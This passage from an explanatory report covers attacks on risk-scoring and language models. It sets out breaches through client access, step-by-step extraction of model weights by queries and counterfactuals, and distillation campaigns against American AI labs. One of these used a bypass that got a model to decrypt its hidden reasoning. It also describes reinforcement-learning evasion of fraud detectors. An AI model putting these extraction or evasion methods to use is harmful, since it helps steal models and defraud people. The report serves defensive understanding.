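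Documented cases of poisoning are fewer and older. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone caused VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to misclassify a family of ransomware by submitting many near-identical samples of it. Both systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent in, as a fraud model does if its seller trains it on clients' reports.

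The strongest recent evidence is for copying, but it covers only language models. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at around the same time. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning, reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies found that the campaigns had begun by late 2024, and that copiers switched automatically to another access route when a seller blocked them. China rejected the allegations. The accusers have commercial and political interests, but three competing companies have reported the same kind of activity.

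None of these campaigns involved a risk score, so the "Realized" label for copying does not mean anyone has stolen a credit or fraud model this way. Membership inference is still labelled "Feasible", which supports the sceptic.

These labels show whether an attack has happened, not how often. A single incident is enough for "Realized", and in October 2025 the catalogue held only 33 case studies, some of them exercises by researchers. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe has added more than 20 case studies and over 45 techniques, with a focus on language models and AI agents. Five banks, including JPMorganChase and Citigroup, took part in the project. Their involvement suggests that large users of risk scores take the threat seriously, but it does not show that anyone has attacked their models.

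Incident records probably undercount attacks by clients. American companies generally have to notify people when an intruder takes certain personal data, but a seller that suspects a client of copying its model can close the account and tell nobody. Surveys of security staff also miss attacks, because a company can report only those it has noticed.

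## How have outsiders got in through a client's access?

Outsiders have repeatedly obtained personal records, and in one case credit scores, through access a seller had granted to a client. Some posed as clients, while others used the connection of a real client or an integration partner. The best-documented cases are American and involve credit bureaus and data brokers, which collect personal records and sell them to businesses. These companies hold the Social Security numbers and birth dates that identity thieves need to borrow money or file tax returns in other people's names.

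### False clients

ChoicePoint, a data broker, sold personal information, including credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. Some of those businesses were fronts that criminals had set up using stolen identities before applying for ChoicePoint accounts, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2013). In 2005 ChoicePoint acknowledged a breach affecting the records of more than 163,000 people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, accused ChoicePoint of ignoring obvious warnings. The FTC alleged that applicants lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. Some reportedly used public fax machines to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint approved them while promising the public that every customer had to pass a "rigorous credentialing process".

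Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company may supply a credit report only to someone with a permissible purpose, such as deciding on a loan. ChoicePoint therefore had to check who its clients were and what they wanted the reports for, and the FTC alleged that it did neither properly. Law enforcement had sent the company subpoenas that pointed to fraudulent activity as early as 2001, but according to the FTC, ChoicePoint did not tighten its approval of clients or begin to monitor them.

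ChoicePoint settled in 2006 without admitting a violation. It paid a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million in compensation for consumers. Together, the two payments came to about $92 for each person affected. ChoicePoint also agreed to visit some clients' premises and to audit how clients used its reports. The FTC later linked at least 800 cases of identity theft to the breach.

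A few years later, Hieu Minh Ngo did more damage as a single false client. From his home in Vietnam, he ran Superget.info, a website that sold Americans' personal data to identity thieves. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2020), after his release from prison, that he began by hacking into MicroBilt, a credit reporting company in New Jersey, but that it kept finding him and closing the gaps. Access as a client was more reliable. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2016), he emailed Court Ventures, a Californian company that resold public records, and said he was a private detective in Singapore who needed to run background checks. He sent doctored documents, and Court Ventures gave him access.

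Ngo wanted the data of another broker, US Info Search, rather than court records. Court Ventures' clients could search that data under an agreement between the two companies, and it included the Social Security numbers and birth dates of more than 200 million Americans. Ngo failed US Info Search's own vetting when he applied there directly, according to its chief executive, Marc Martin. In a statement reprinted by the blogger Dissent (2014) in *Pointing fingers, Thursday edition*, Martin said his company accepted only about 20 percent of business applicants. Martin was defending his company, but if he was right, its strict vetting failed to keep the data from Ngo because a partner with looser vetting sold the same data.

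Court Ventures charged Ngo 14 cents a lookup, and he charged his customers about $1. His first invoice, in December 2010, was for 60,000 queries. By early 2012 he was averaging 160,000 a month. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) reported that investigators counted about 3.1 million queries over 18 months. At 14 cents each, they would have cost Ngo about $434,000, which is close to Martin's figure of $500,000.

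Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012. Ngo, a Court Ventures client, kept his access for about nine more months, paying by wire transfer from banks in Asia. The US Secret Service noticed him and told Experian. Tony Hadley, an Experian executive, told a Senate committee in December 2013 that before the purchase the company "didn't have total access to all the information we needed" to vet Court Ventures fully.

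Checking Ngo's documents more closely might have kept him out in 2010. Anyone who reviewed his bills could have exposed him in any month after that, because a private detective making 160,000 lookups a month would be investigating more than 5,000 people a day.

Tschopp (2013) disputed the headlines on Experian's behalf, writing in *Experian's Database Not Accessed by Scammer* that "no Experian database was accessed". That was accurate in a narrow sense, since the records came from US Info Search, but an Experian company sold them to Ngo for nine months. Hadley also told the senators that nobody had alleged any harm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison*, the tax authorities later confirmed that criminals had filed $65 million in fraudulent returns in the names of 13,673 people whose data Ngo's sites had sold. Some of those records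 may not have come through Court Ventures, because Ngo had other sources.

Ngo's customers could search the records of 200 million people, the figure that appears in many accounts of the case. Nobody has published how many people they actually looked up. That number could exceed the 3.1 million queries, because one search usually listed several people with similar names. KrebsOnSecurity put the upper limit at about 30 million records.

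Experian's subsidiary did not tell the people affected. In 2022, ten years after the Secret Service's warning, it paid $1 million to settle with 40 states, according to the Alaska Attorney General's *Attorney General Taylor Announces Settlement with Experian-Owned Company* (2022). It also promised to vet third parties more strictly before giving them access to personal information.

### A careless client

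A genuine client can also let strangers in by accident. In 2021 Bill Demirkapi, a student at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was looking for a student loan and found a lender that offered to check his eligibility on its website. The page collected his name, address and date of birth, and its code sent them to an Experian API that looked up credit scores.

Demirkapi found that he could call the API himself without a password or key, and still get an answer when he entered zeros as the date of birth. Anyone who knew a person's name and mailing address could therefore fetch that person's credit score and up to four risk factors explaining why it was not higher. He wrote a small program to automate the lookups. KrebsOnSecurity tried it on a friend, with permission, and the score matched the one the friend had obtained from Experian.

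The connection did not check whether the caller was really the lender, or whether the caller knew any non-public fact about the person being scored. The first failure was probably the lender's, because Demirkapi's access ended when the lender's connection was switched off. The second looks more like Experian's. Demirkapi argued that Experian should require a non-public fact for every lookup of this kind, so that one badly built website could not expose everyone's score.

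He refused to tell Experian which lender it was. He suspected that hundreds or even thousands of companies used the same API, and he expected Experian to close only that lender's connection. Experian found the lender without his help. It said it had confirmed "a single instance" of the problem and resolved it with its partner, and that the situation "did not implicate or compromise any of Experian's systems". It did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's further questions, including one about the lack of real authentication.

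Demirkapi gave no second example, so his estimate of how many lenders had the same fault is a guess. Experian's reply did not address that estimate, because fixing one lender's website does not show that the others are safe. KrebsOnSecurity reported no criminal use of this gap, but fraudsters exploited a similar one at about the same time. The insurer Geico disclosed that they had used a bug in its website to steal driving licence numbers, which helped them make false claims for unemployment benefits.

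### A compromised partner

The 700Credit breach of 2025 began at an integration partner, a small firm that handled finance and accounting for vehicle dealers without their own finance office. 700Credit runs credit and identity checks for about 18,000 dealerships in North America, and more than 200 partners connect to it through APIs.

Attackers broke into that partner firm in July. The firm did not warn 700Credit, according to Rankiteo's *700Credit’s Ken Hill on recent data breach*, which reprints a report by the trade outlet CBT News. The attackers learned from the firm's communication logs how its software requested records from 700Credit. They also obtained valid credentials and decryption keys, according to American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers*. 700Credit encrypted its data all the way to the firm, but this did not protect the data from someone who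 could pose as the firm.

The partner's software retrieved a car buyer's details by sending a consumer reference ID to 700Credit's API. The API checked that the credentials were valid but not that the record belonged to the account requesting it, so it returned data for any valid ID, CDG News reported. "We weren't validating the consumer reference IDs to the original requestor," said Ken Hill, 700Credit's managing director.

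OWASP ranks this missing ownership check first among API risks. Nobody would discover it in ordinary use, because each dealer's software requests only its own customers' numbers. A tester would find it only by logging in as one client and requesting another client's record.

The missing ownership check also made the breach larger, because the attackers could use the stolen credentials to reach the customer records of every dealer whose reference numbers they could guess. With the check, they would have reached only the records that belonged to the small firm's account.

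The attackers started guessing on October 25. They sent millions of requests, some with consecutive numbers and some with random ones. 700Credit's security team noticed the surge and disabled the API, but by then the attackers had copied about a fifth of the consumer data from the previous five months. SecurityWeek's *700Credit Data Breach Impacts 5.8 Million Individuals* reports that 5,836,521 people were affected. The attackers took names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

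Accounts of how long the copying lasted range from an hour and a half to five months. The five-month figure, from Hackread's *700Credit Data Breach Exposing Details of 5.6 Million Consumers*, seems to be the period over which the stolen records were collected rather than the length of the theft. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Nessel Urges Consumers to Protect Their Personal Information Following 700Credit Data Breach* (2025), dealers had collected the stolen data between May and October. 700Credit's letter to dealers, obtained by CDG News (2025), also refers to credit applications from those months.

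CBT News reports that the attack lasted more than two weeks. That is hard to reconcile with American Banker's account, in which the attackers messaged 700Credit on October 31, six days after they began, to signal that they had stopped. They had continued the attack after the company disabled the API, so the longer figure may include failed attempts.

Both remaining accounts of how long the attack lasted come from 700Credit. American Banker reports that it lasted an hour and a half, the time the security team took to detect it and disable the API. But the company's filing with Maine's attorney general dates the breach to October 25 to 27. Its other notices do not show which account is right. In a Nebraska filing, 700Credit (2025) wrote only that it became aware of suspicious activity "on or around October 25". Copying 5.8 million people's records in 90 minutes would have required more than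 1,000 a second, which is fast but possible with automated requests. The copying therefore probably lasted between an hour and a half and three days.

What happened to the data afterwards is also uncertain. Hill said there had been "several heated conversations" about paying the attackers, but did not confirm whether 700Credit paid. He believed the data was secure because the attackers had given assurances, though he admitted this meant trusting the people who had attacked the company. According to Claim Depot, someone offered 8.4 million 700Credit customer records for sale on November 16. The offer may have been a bluff, since it exceeded the company's count by more than 2 million and included employment details, which 700Credit does not list among the stolen data. 700Credit said it had no evidence of identity theft or fraud resulting from the breach.

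### A leaked key

An outsider can use an access key leaked by a client or vendor to get in without forging documents or breaking in. In October 2026 Denver Health Medical Plan disclosed that a breach involving one of its vendors, SquareML, may have exposed the information of 238,000 people. *Vendor Key Leak Puts Data of 238,000 Denver Health Plan Members at Risk* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone could have used a leaked SquareML access key to open a database of personal and health information. This describes a possible exposure, not a confirmed theft, but it suggests that the database accepted the key without further proof of who was using it.

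Companies that store keys for many clients are especially attractive targets. The same month, OpenCode disclosed a breach of its Console, a tool that held users' keys to AI models. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk* that the breach affected 1.4 percent of users and may have exposed keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. The partners that hold their customers' credit bureau passwords create the same kind of risk for sellers of scores.

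### What the cases share

In each confirmed case, the seller's system answered requests it should have refused, through a channel built for clients. This explains why the companies' statements are similar. Experian said that nobody had accessed its database in the Ngo case and that the lender's website had not compromised its systems. Hill said that the attackers "never got access to our production systems". These statements may all be true, but people's details still got out. Martin argued that the Ngo case was not technically a data breach, because Court Ventures had approved the access.

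The sellers were also poor at noticing misuse. Law enforcement spotted the false clients of ChoicePoint and Court Ventures, and a student found the open connection to Experian. Only 700Credit is known to have caught the outsiders itself, and they were conspicuous because they sent millions of requests in a short time. Ngo's customers averaged about four queries a minute, a rate at which looking up 5.8 million people would have taken three years. Ngo also paid for every query, so his account looked like a valuable client's.

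In April 2008 ChoicePoint turned off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases, and did not notice for four months. During that time an unknown person searched the database for 30 days and exposed the records of 13,750 people. The FTC alleged that a working tool would probably have revealed the searches much sooner, and ChoicePoint paid another $275,000.

In these cases, outsiders obtained, or could have obtained, personal records and, through the lender's website, credit scores with their risk factors. None of the cases involved copying a model. Someone who collected a million scores from the website would still have had little to train a surrogate model on, because the site did not reveal the balances and payment histories behind each score.

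## Can a client copy the model by querying it?

A client that buys a submitted-data score writes the inputs and sees the answers. If the model is of the simplest kind, the client can copy it exactly with a few dozen queries and school algebra.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic model with two features, x₁ and x₂, computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and returns the score s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a probability. The seller keeps the weights w₁ and w₂ and the intercept b secret. But the client can calculate z from the score, because z = ln(s/(1 − s)), so every answer gives it one linear equation in the three unknowns. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 answers are enough to find them all, as long as no equation follows from the others.

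Suppose the hidden numbers are 2, −1 and −0.5. Three queries recover them:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score s | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ + b = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

The first row gives b, and subtracting b from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The client can check its copy with a fourth query. For the input (1, 1) the copy gives 0.6225, and the seller's answer should match.

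The camera shop's fraud model has three features, so the shop would need to submit four orders to copy it: one with none of the features and three with one feature each. The answers would be 0.67, 7.59, 2.93 and 0.25 percent. Even from these rounded answers, the shop could recover all four hidden numbers to within about 0.01. At 5 cents a query, the copy would cost 20 cents.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many features it has, not on how much data the seller needed to train it. A seller may have spent years collecting ten million labelled orders, but if the model trained on them has only three weights and an intercept, a client can calculate all four values from four answers.

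### The first experiments

Tramèr and colleagues turned this algebra into a practical attack in 2016. They used public data sets as stand-ins for confidential ones, and the only models they attacked on commercial services were ones they had trained in their own accounts. The experiments therefore show how much information the services' answers revealed, but not that anyone had copied a seller's model.

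| Model copied | What the API returned | Queries | Agreement on tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic models on several public data sets | Probabilities | 41 on average, 113 at most | 100% |
| Logistic model on Amazon | Probabilities | 1,485 | 100% |
| Neural network with 2,225 unknown weights | Probabilities | 11,125 | 99.96% |
| Decision tree on BigML, trained on German credit data | Category and confidence | 1,150 | 100% |
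| Logistic models on several public data sets | Category only | 827 on average | Over 99% |

At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, even the largest of the ordinary logistic models would have cost less than 6 cents to copy.

The Amazon model took more queries because Amazon's service first divided each numerical feature into ranges and gave each range its own weight. The researchers changed one feature at a time to find the values at which the model's output jumped. Once they knew where the ranges began and ended, they could solve for the weights as before. The attack took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents.

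With a neural network, the equations are no longer linear, so a computer has to search for weights that reproduce the answers. The search may stop at a near match, which explains the missing 0.04 percent. A rough copy takes far fewer queries. With 1,112 queries, half the number of unknown weights, the copy agreed with the original on 98 percent of test cases.

Withholding the probabilities slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the API in the worked example returned only "high risk" when the probability is above 50 percent and "low risk" otherwise. The input (0, 0) is low risk and (1, 0) is high risk, so the answer changes somewhere between them. The client queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. After ten queries it has located the change at x₁ = 0.25, to within a thousandth. A second search between (0, 1) and (1, 1) finds the change at x₁ =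 0.75. The line through these two points separates all high-risk inputs from all low-risk ones.

This takes 24 queries instead of three, and the client still can't work out the probabilities, because doubling all three hidden numbers would change them without moving the line. For their logistic models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for such a search to work well, 50 times as many as with probabilities. They needed only 827 when they trained a surrogate and repeatedly queried the inputs for which its predictions were least certain. At 5 cents each, 2,050 queries cost about $100, which would not deter a company that spends thousands of dollars a month on scores.

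### Copying a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests, such as "Is the price above $400?", in which each path ends at a leaf. Every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so small changes to an input usually don't change the score, and a client has no smooth formula to solve.

Tramèr and colleagues used the score as a label for the leaf that produced it. If few leaves share the same score and confidence value, two identical answers almost certainly come from the same leaf. Suppose a fraud tree gives a $900 order a score of 27.31. The copier sends the order again with a price of $1 and gets a different score, so the score must change at some price in between. The copier halves the gap with each new query and, after about ten, finds that the change happens at $400. It does the same for higher prices and then for every other feature, until it knows all the conditions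 that lead to the 27.31 leaf. Each new score marks another leaf to explore, and the copy is complete when none are left.

BigML's trees could be copied with fewer queries because the service accepted requests with missing features. When the tree needed a feature that was missing, the service returned the result for the point it had reached. An empty request therefore returned the result for the top of the tree. The researchers then added one feature at a time to find which one the first test used, and worked downwards from there. This cut the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150 for the German credit tree, which had 26 leaves, and from 101,057 to 29,609 for a tree with 318 leaves.

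*TrEEStealer* (2026), a paper mainly about stealing trees through hardware leaks, notes that a provider can easily close this shortcut by refusing incomplete requests. The slower attack would still work, as the German credit tree shows. Refusing incomplete requests would also be awkward for a seller such as MaxMind, which lets shops leave out details they don't collect.

The slower attack is less accurate when many leaves share a score. One of the trees had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and without the shortcut the copy agreed with it on 92 percent of test cases. A seller that returns whole-number scores would create many duplicates.

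### Approximate copies of larger models

Many models for tabular data combine a large number of decision trees. A random forest trains the trees separately and combines their predictions. Gradient boosting trains them in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The 2016 attack doesn't apply to these models because their answers don't identify a single leaf.

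A copier can still train a surrogate on whatever answers it collects. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on five kinds of model, including random forests, using six public data sets and at most 1,000 queries per model. The attacker started with a handful of realistic examples and knew which kind of model it was copying.

Their attack first queries a varied set of realistic-looking inputs. It then takes pairs of inputs that got different answers and halves the gap between them eight times, which concentrates queries near the point where the prediction changes. The remaining queries change one feature at a time. Finally, the attacker trains a surrogate model on all the categories collected.

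The results varied widely. On a data set that matches soil and weather conditions to 17 crops, the copy of a random forest agreed with the original on 91 percent of new cases. On handwritten digits, agreement was 73 percent for a random forest and 50 percent for a single decision tree.

These percentages don't apply to fraud scores. Choosing among 17 crops or ten digits is harder than separating fraud from honest orders, so copies of a fraud model should agree with the original more often. But agreement is a poor measure when fraud is rare. About 3 percent of minFraud scores are 50 or higher. If a shop rejects those orders, a copy that approved every order would agree with the shop's decisions about 97 percent of the time but catch no fraud. A client that wants to save money needs to know how well the copy detects the few risky orders.

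The study also shows how much a copier loses by not training on the probabilities. Magara and colleagues used them only to decide which queries to keep exploring from, and trained their copy on the categories alone. For a logistic model on the digits data, the copy reached only 86 percent agreement after 1,000 queries, although the model has just 170 unknowns. With precise probabilities, the equation-solving method should recover such a model completely from 170 queries.

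The main gap in this evidence is the lack of experiments on boosted trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proved that a copier can exactly reconstruct any boosted-tree model if the API returns a certain kind of explanation, but its experiments covered only single trees and random forests. Magara and colleagues did not test boosted models either.

### What explanations give away

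Some explanations contain far more information than the score they come with. The most revealing is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. For a logistic model, the gradient equals s(1 − s) times the weights. In the worked example, the query (0, 0) would return the score 0.3775 and the gradient (0.470, −0.235). The client divides the gradient by 0.3775 × 0.6225, which is 0.235, and gets the weights 2 and −1. The client can then calculate the intercept from the score. One query replaces three here, and it would replace 101 if the model had 100 features. According to Magara and colleagues, Milli and colleagues first showed in 2019 that gradients are enough to reconstruct linear models exactly.

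Few clients would ask for a gradient, but many would like to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that leads to a different outcome. A refused borrower might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if they had owed $2,000 less.

For a linear or logistic model, a single counterfactual can reveal the entire line between approval and refusal, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. In the worked example, the nearest point to (0, 0) on the 50 percent line is (0.2, −0.1). The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the client knows both a point on the line and the line's direction. The step (0.2, −0.1) is also one-tenth of the weights. The client can't work out that factor from the counterfactual alone, but can with the ordinary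 score for (0, 0).

The result depends on how the seller measures the size of a change. If the seller adds up the changes to each feature, the nearest point is (0.25, 0), reached by changing only the feature with the larger weight. The client then learns one point on the line but not the line's direction. Otto and colleagues show that *d* + 1 counterfactuals are enough to copy the model in such cases, so a seller can slow copying by choosing a different measure of distance.

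Their proof assumes that every feature can take any numerical value, which is not true of a yes-or-no feature such as whether someone uses an anonymising network. The finding is still awkward for lenders. Otto and colleagues point out that banking regulation favours linear models because people can understand them, but the same simplicity makes these models the easiest to copy.

Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2020 that a copier could also use counterfactuals to train an accurate surrogate of a model that is too complicated to solve. Wang and colleagues improved the method in 2022 by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave them pairs of points on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

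Khouna and colleagues went further and made exact copies of decision trees. Their attack starts at the centre of the space of possible inputs and requests a counterfactual, the nearest input with a different outcome. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), then the model must divide cases at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker cuts the space in two at that value and repeats the procedure in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same outcome and it needs no more queries. The copy is complete when no parts are left to search.

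On data that included credit-card defaults and German loans, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method to copy a decision tree perfectly. It also copied random forests, which the older method could not. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. A model that divides each of ten features into five ranges and gives neighbouring combinations different outcomes has almost ten million regions to map, though trained models are usually much simpler.

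The attack also requires an API that returns the exact nearest counterfactual and lets the client restrict the search to any part of the input space. Magara and colleagues doubt that real explanation services often do this, and an honest client would seem to have little need for it. Returning less exact counterfactuals does not necessarily protect the model, however. Khouna and colleagues found that the two surrogate-based attacks worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

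A ranked list of the features that mattered most gives away much less. An earlier attack called Autolycus used such rankings to decide which features to change next, and it copied models successfully, but the rankings gave it little help. Magara and colleagues tested this by replacing the rankings with random choices and leaving everything else the same. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and data set, agreement between the copy and the original was 0.2 percentage points lower with rankings from SHAP, a popular explanation method, than with random choices.

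Another popular method, LIME, also returns the range that each feature's value falls into. Those ranges did help the attacker, by 6.7 percentage points on average and by as much as 41 on the crop data. But by default LIME takes them from the quartiles of its background data, and an attacker with a small sample of similar data can calculate nearly the same ranges. Hiding them therefore gives the seller little protection, unless the attacker's sample leaves out most kinds of case.

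On this evidence, the reason codes on a credit score should be of limited use to a copier, because they name factors without saying how much each one counted. Numeric multipliers are more useful. In the invented fraud model, the lens order scored 27, with a multiplier of 3.5 for the foreign address and 11 for the anonymous connection. If the shop knows that the seller applied the connection first, it can divide 27 by 3.5 to get 7.7 percent, then by 11 to get 0.7 percent. Converting the three percentages back to z gives weights of 2.47 and 1.49 and an intercept of −4.95, compared with true values of 2.5, 1.5 and −5. The shop has recovered three of the four hidden numbers almost exactly from the rounded figures in one explained answer. A real fraud model would have more features and probably a more complicated formula, but a copier would still learn more from multipliers than from a score alone.

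### Why file-based scores resist

All of these methods need inputs that the copier can choose, or at least see. A client that buys a file-based score can work out z, but in the equation z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b it knows neither the weights nor the features. Each additional score adds an equation, but also new unknown features.

The protection weakens when the client also buys the credit report, as mortgage lenders normally do. A scorecard with twelve features and four ranges for each would have 36 point values and a constant to find, since one range per feature can serve as the baseline. A lender with 10,000 reports and their scores would have far more equations than it needs, even though it chose none of the inputs. It would still have to guess which features the model uses and where the ranges begin and end, so it would probably get a good approximation rather than an exact copy.

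Scores computed from data the client submits can also have a part that is protected from copying, such as the part of a minFraud score that comes from MaxMind's own records. A shop can learn how a high price or a foreign delivery address affects the score by varying them, but it can't learn the history of an IP address it has never queried. Tramèr and colleagues reverse-engineered Amazon's transformation of the inputs, but that was a fixed rule, not a look-up in a private database. A copy of the formula becomes less useful as a fraud score depends more on private records.

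### Copying language models

Large language models have too many weights to solve for, so clients who want to copy one use distillation. They send it many prompts, collect the answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model without permission breaks the rival's terms of service.

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three sought the abilities that Anthropic considered most distinctive, such as reasoning, writing software and using other programs.

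Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek also had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

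Anthropic said it was highly confident about which company was behind each campaign. It relied on IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff at the company. The announcement describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, and it quotes no reply from the three companies.

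A seller of a simple risk score could not detect copying from the patterns that exposed these campaigns, because 41 queries would not stand out from a shop's ordinary traffic. Sellers of language models have therefore had a much better chance of noticing that someone was copying their models.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, saying that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other leading developers (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a more unusual campaign that targeted the model's hidden reasoning, the internal record it produces while working through a task.

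OpenAI keeps most of this reasoning from users, but its service passed an encrypted version through the conversation. The copiers pasted encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a low level of this activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users. By the time it stopped the campaign on July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

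A limit on queries per account would hardly have affected users who sent four prompts each. But unlike a client that solves for a model's weights, these copiers also depended on a software flaw, which OpenAI fixed by preventing users from decrypting reasoning from one conversation in another.

Hidden reasoning helps someone copy a model in much the same way as an explanation of a risk score, because it shows how the model reached its answer. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that OpenAI tested this by training smaller models on software and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei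 objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

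### How much did distillation contribute?

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic named. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China rejects all of the accusations.

The accusers differ on how much Chinese developers' progress depends on this copying. Anthropic wrote that the developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The agencies went further, calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that each new American model gives Chinese developers more gains to secure, just as AI is beginning to speed up its own development. All three positions support tighter controls, and Anthropic says the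 campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips.

Some details in the government's warning are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The two listed models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been available since the start of that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies are more specific about Moonshot's newer work. They say it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

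The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek may have paid little for that data. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments in which sellers measure text), ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2 percent of the published figure. The cost of the research that produced the American models would be a larger omission.

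The volume of copied text doesn't settle the argument either, because developers can use a small amount of good material late in training, when it has a large effect on how a model reasons. Grades and written-out reasoning are especially useful at that stage. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 words, they came to 300 million words, which is a tiny share of the trillions that a large language model learns from but could still have affected how the model reasons.

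A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the results. OpenAI's experiment with smaller models comes closest, but it compared two kinds of distilled data and did not include a rival's model. The accused companies are in the best position to run the full comparison because they know what went into their models.

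## Can applicants, fraudsters or clients distort the score?

A fraudster who has a copy of a fraud model can use it to find an order that the original will accept. Fraudsters can also attempt this form of evasion without a copy, by placing different orders and seeing which ones go through. A loan applicant can raise a score by lying, but also by paying off debt, which may make the applicant a better risk. If a seller trains its model on clients' reports, one client's false reports may change the scores sold to every other client.

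### Searching for an order that passes

A fraudster with a copy of the model could work out offline that an ordinary home connection would cut the lens order's score from 27 to 2.9, and the seller would see only the finished order. A client doesn't need a copy, because it can keep resubmitting an order, changing one detail each time, until the score crosses the cut-off. A card thief usually has neither a copy nor a client's account. The thief sees only whether a payment goes through, and a refusal may get the stolen card blocked.

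*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a card thief with a program that used reinforcement learning to choose the details of each payment, such as the amount. The only feedback it received was whether the detector accepted the payment. Every query was an attempted fraud, so the program could not practise beforehand. In the hardest version, it could neither see nor change the features that the detector calculated from the history of the card and the payment terminal.

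On artificial card data, the attack's success depended heavily on the type of detector. Against a neural network, 80 percent of the first 300 frauds succeeded, and 97 percent of the first 4,000. Against a random forest, the figures were 24 and 28 percent. The forest already missed almost a fifth of ordinary frauds, so the attack added fairly little. When the program could set every feature, including the history, 75 percent of its 4,000 attempts against the forest succeeded.

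Even at a 28 percent success rate, about 2,900 of the 4,000 attempts would fail, and the thief might lose a card each time. The simulation also left the detectors unchanged, whereas a real seller might retrain its model before the thief had finished learning.

On real European card payments from 2013, the program averaged 64 percent against a random forest when it could control only a quarter of the features and could not see half of them. That figure is hard to interpret because the publishers of the data had scrambled the features to hide their meaning, so the researchers had to pick at random which ones the thief controlled.

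An attacker could train a surrogate model on past payments, but Lunghi and colleagues expect few criminals to have enough payments with known outcomes. A criminal could instead pose as a shop, as Ngo posed as a detective, and buy scores for invented orders.

### Why a table is harder to alter than a picture

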